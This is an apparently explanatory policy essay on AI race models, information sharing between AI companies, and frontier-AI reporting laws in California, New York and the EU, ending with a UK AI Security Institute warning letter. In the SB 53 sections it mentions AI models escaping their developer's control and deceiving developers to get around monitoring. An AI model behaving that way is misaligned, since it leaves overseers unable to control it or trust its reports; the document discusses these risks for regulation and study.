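Even where the law allows companies to warn each other, it may not be wise. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that a journal published in 2016, modelled a race to build a powerful AI and found that knowing more about rivals could make disaster more likely. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely.
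2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
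5. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given how the others choose.

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| What the teams know | The winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
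| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

The weaker team's options explain the last row. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, the weaker team can catch up only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster if it won. If the leader were any more careful, the weaker team could overtake it and still have some chance of success.

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the chance of disaster. If two teams each have a capability of 1.8 and know only their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If they learn that they are tied, both abandon precautions and disaster is certain. But if the capabilities are 1.1 and 0.1, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.55, which leaves a 45% chance of disaster. Once it learns that it is far ahead, it can choose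 full safety. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities in this example, the information does more harm than good.

The result depends on how hostile the teams are. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. In their version, a team's chance of winning is:

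1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here *e* is about 2.718, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and almost 100% if *m* is 60.

When luck matters more, closely matched teams gain less by cutting corners, so learning that they are close is less dangerous. In an example with two teams, enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. It is still at least as safe for teams not to know even their own capabilities as to have private knowledge, but no company can choose not to know its own.

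It is unclear whether a lead in AI development would be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one and the route to it is clear. This fits AI fairly well, and if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow. But competitors have often caught up with the leading model within months, so being first may not give a company much lasting advantage.

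Their historical examples are suggestive but don't test the model. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had four. The case is better evidence that an unsupported boast can start a race than that a proven one would stop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviets had proved a large lead. That seems doubtful, since proof of hundreds of Soviet missiles could just as easily have frightened the Americans into building more.

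*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of uncertain length. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices. This is another reason for caution, because a company that tells its competitors it has a dangerous new capability may also be telling them that they are behind.

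### Whether to warn a competitor

In the race models, teams already know exactly how dangerous the technology is and learn only about each other's capabilities. A real warning can also tell a competitor about a danger it had underestimated, which is much of the reason to send one. The competitor might then test its own models for the same ability, strengthen its filters or delay a release. If it would have reached the same capability within months anyway, the warning gives it time to prepare, and the sender loses little of its lead.

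A warning could also lead to a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker side agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Bohr hoped to find out, before the bomb was ready, whether Stalin would accept restraint. A company might similarly learn more about a competitor's intentions by approaching it early.

A company that urges competitors to slow down would benefit if they did, so they have little reason to believe its warning without evidence. They can check a reported jailbreak by trying it on their own models, but a claim about another company's unreleased model is much harder to check. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but Felstead notes that they tested only publicly available models. A shared auditor could examine unreleased models and tell competitors only what they need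 to know.

AI companies therefore have the strongest case for sharing information about known attacks, failed safeguards and tests that other developers should run. This information helps competitors protect their models without showing them how to build better ones, and it is also the safest to share under competition law. The case is weakest for sharing training methods and the size of a company's lead. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report applies to training methods, and the race models are a reason to be careful about disclosing a lead.

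Warnings about capabilities fall in between, because a company can't say that models can now do something dangerous without hinting that its own model can. If the company is about to announce the capability publicly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, competitors will soon know anyway. Telling them privately a few weeks earlier would give away little and leave them more time to check their own models. If the company plans to keep the model secret for a year, the same warning could lead competitors to race for the capability, which it was meant to prevent.

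## What AI companies must tell governments

Some governments now require AI companies to report on the risks of their most powerful models, whereas companies choose what they tell each other through the Frontier Model Forum. California's law covers most of the leading American developers and sets rules for what they may leave out.

### What California's law requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An equally dangerous model trained with fewer calculations could fall outside the law.

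The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

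A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, what precautions it takes and how it uses outside assessors. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells the office it will follow another "reasonable schedule".

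This leaves the company a lot of freedom, because it carries out the assessment, decides how to summarise it and can change the timetable. One company could send one page and another 50 pages about equally dangerous models, and both might comply.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. But discovering a dangerous capability does not count, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. If a company found that an unreleased model could design a new nerve agent, California might not hear about it until the next quarterly summary.

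### Redactions, and who can see the originals

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redactions, as far as the concerns behind the redactions allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Requiring companies to give a reason for redactions could help readers tell commercial redactions from safety ones, which they could not do with METR's report on Anthropic. But a company can cite both reasons at once. The law also doesn't require a company to say whether its conclusions depend on the missing material, as METR did in its report. A company could write that it removed "details of training methods" whether it had cut a footnote or most of the evidence.

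SB 53 does not expressly give any official the right to demand unredacted originals. The Office of Emergency Services can read what companies send, but the law gives it no power to demand more, inspect a company or test a model. Only California's Attorney General can sue for a violation, and could ask the court to order the company to produce the unredacted text. The Attorney General also has general powers to subpoena documents in an investigation. The rule that companies must keep the unredacted text for five years is useful mainly because it preserves evidence for such a case.

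### How California might catch a false claim

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives companies a reason not to lie, but only if someone is likely to find out. The exception would make it hard to punish a statement like Anthropic's in August, which was arguably accurate but left out how uncertain the company was.

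The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company subject to the main duties earns more than that in a day, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. Bad publicity and lawsuits from investors would probably worry a large developer more.

Employees who have seen the evidence are best placed to expose a false statement. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger. The company can't punish them for reporting this to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Employees are a valuable check, but officials can't control when one will come forward.

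According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the law would have required companies to have an outside auditor examine their compliance every year starting in 2030, which would have given the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. A company must explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to let them see everything.

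### Whether federal law overrides it

SB 53 is still in force, but federal law can override it. So far, no attempt to override state AI laws has produced a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a privacy group disputes the government's power to override state laws without Congress.

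Congress could override SB 53 with a federal law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version on 19 November that would leave stronger state laws in place. Her party, the Democrats, takes control of the House in January, which improves the revised version's chances. Its full text is not yet public, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI as of 2 December.

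### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and copies much of California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the main differences. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and will send their reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The office can share summaries about internal models with other agencies, whereas SB 53 expressly allows sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees. The office can also write further reporting rules, so it could later require more than a summary.

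Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the European Union relies more on telling the regulator than on telling the public. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties.

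Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They may redact the copies they give the Office only where national security law requires it, but they can publish shorter versions. The model report must also cover how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission test a company's claims, a power that SB 53 does not give California. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

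| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ calculations; main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | The same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Recipient | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the financial regulator | The AI Office, with summaries for the public |
| Detail on internal use | A summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | A summary every three months | A description in the report on each model |
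| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Confidentiality | Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests | Restricted access, but the office can share with other agencies | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Power to verify | The Attorney General can sue | The Attorney General can sue, and the office can add reporting rules | The Commission can demand documents and test models |

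The EU's powers are the strongest of the three, but they apply in fewer situations than the table suggests. A company must submit the model report when it puts a model on the European market, so it may never have to submit one for a model it uses only for research in California.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

These laws have little to say about whom a government should warn once it learns of a dangerous capability. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for the United States based on the way researchers report software flaws. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for good or harm, such as skill at finding those flaws. The system would work roughly like this:

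1. A "finder" obtains evidence that a model has a capability that could seriously threaten public safety. The finder would often be the developer, but could be an outside researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a "coordinator" in the US government. Some of these reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator decides which reports matter and sends them to "defenders", meaning the government agencies and companies that can do something about the danger.
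4. The defenders study the problem and respond, for example by fixing vulnerable systems.

If a coordinator passed on warnings, the finder of a dangerous capability would not need to know who was at risk. With Mythos Preview, a coordinator could have warned CISA, which could then have told hospitals and water companies to prepare for more attacks. Instead, Anthropic chose which organisations received the model first.

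A coordinator could also limit what each defender learns. It could tell a hospital to install updates faster without sharing the prompt that makes a model find software flaws. This works less well for biological weapons, because there may be nothing to patch and the people developing a treatment might need the dangerous details.

When the proposal appeared, an executive order already required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, parts of the proposed system have developed separately. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets companies warn each other. California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and can forward them to the federal government. The US has a federal centre that tests models, but according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping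 point* (2026), it gets only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Congress has not given any agency all of the coordinator's duties.

### What to report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code spells out what companies should disclose about the models they use internally. They include models that the public can also use, if the company relies on them for sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining its training systems. They propose questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and would start with these four:

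1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the process for training its leading models does a human expert review, and how?

The second question is the most useful for early warning, because the answer would reveal a sharp increase in hacking ability before release. The answer to the fourth is probably the easiest to check, since a company can keep a record of who approved each change.

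Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but a model can change a great deal in three months. They acknowledge that frequent changes might tempt companies to rush their reports. To reduce the work, they suggest that a company whose risks have barely changed could largely reaffirm its previous report.

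Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators can later use published documents against them. That seems optimistic after Anthropic's August report, which METR could compare with the private version only because Anthropic gave it access. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify without such access.

Compulsory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for problems. California asks for a summary of any assessment a company has made, so a company that investigates less has less to report. The company must still carry out the assessments it has promised in its framework, but it writes that framework itself.

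Several other proposals from 2026 would let outsiders check the companies directly. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary openness goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that these evaluators would be independent and that the government could block unsafe models.

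These ideas would do more to catch a misleading claim than a longer reporting form would. They also require more trust in the inspectors, who would see most of what the company wants to keep secret.

### The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister

Britain's AISI already gets unusual access to secret models by cooperating with their developers. It was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

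On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned the prime minister in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They called this belief highly uncertain. They also wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating.

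Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes another passage from the letter, which says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

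The passages Burnham and the press quoted contain no test results and no company or model names, so the public had to rely mainly on AISI's reputation. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview, by contrast, included test results.

AISI is a more credible source than a company because it has no shares or models to sell. It has some interest in showing that its work matters, but a hedged warning is not an obvious way to exaggerate. A bigger problem is that its warning may not be independent, because METR had publicly reported an acceleration at Anthropic less than four weeks earlier. The quoted passages don't show how AISI reached its view. If it used its own tests, the letter is valuable corroboration, but if it relied on METR's report or the same company data, the two warnings are partly the same evidence.

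Burnham took the warning seriously. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The letter was probably not his only reason. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated, and he was dealing with a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

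He could act without seeing the details because AISI works for his government and he could ask its staff questions. Other people could not do this. Four days later, Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee METR's full report, so MPs still had AISI's conclusion but not the evidence behind METR's conclusion. The letter's main claim will also be hard to judge, because a warning that something "could" happen is not false if it doesn't happen.

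### Objections to confidential reporting

A government that collects companies' secrets may fail to protect them. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced the department to take services offline. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes Burnham as saying that the attackers had used AI tools, though he reported no evidence that they had taken personal data. He also told MPs that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

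The harm from a leak depends on what the government holds. A summary stating that a model can find flaws in hospital software would help a thief far less than the prompts and results. California's reliance on summaries makes claims harder to check but limits the damage from a leak. Officials who need more detail could read it at the company's offices. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* accepts that access creates security risks but recommends that these not hinder safety-critical evaluations.

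California also guards against the release of sensitive information that companies report, a risk that worried the scientists who withheld the botulinum toxin sequence. The Legislature exempted companies' confidential reports from the state's Public Records Act, and the office must restrict summaries about internal models to staff with a specific need to know.

The same secrecy makes it harder to notice regulatory capture, when a regulator becomes too close to the companies it oversees. From 2027 California's office must publish yearly anonymised figures on safety incidents. But SB 53 doesn't require any public account of what the office does with the summaries about internal models, so the public may never learn whether anyone acted on them.

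AISI depends on AI companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. In September, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, which showed how easily a company can withhold a model. A legal right of access would help because a company could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by refusing the next test. The letter to Burnham is modest evidence that AISI will still give bad news, although criticising the whole industry is easier than criticising one company that it needs.

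Many governments also lack the expertise to judge what they receive. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and New York chose a financial regulator. METR's specialists had 11 weeks and far more evidence than a quarterly summary would contain, and they still disagreed about Anthropic's progress. An official without technical training could miss an important warning in such a summary.

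AISI shows that a government can build the necessary expertise. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The Star reports that security experts cited them widely. But judging by the comparison with its American counterpart, AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, and few states would pay for an institute that size. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A state could also hire outside specialists to read companies' reports, but California would first have to decide whether they count as staff who need to know.
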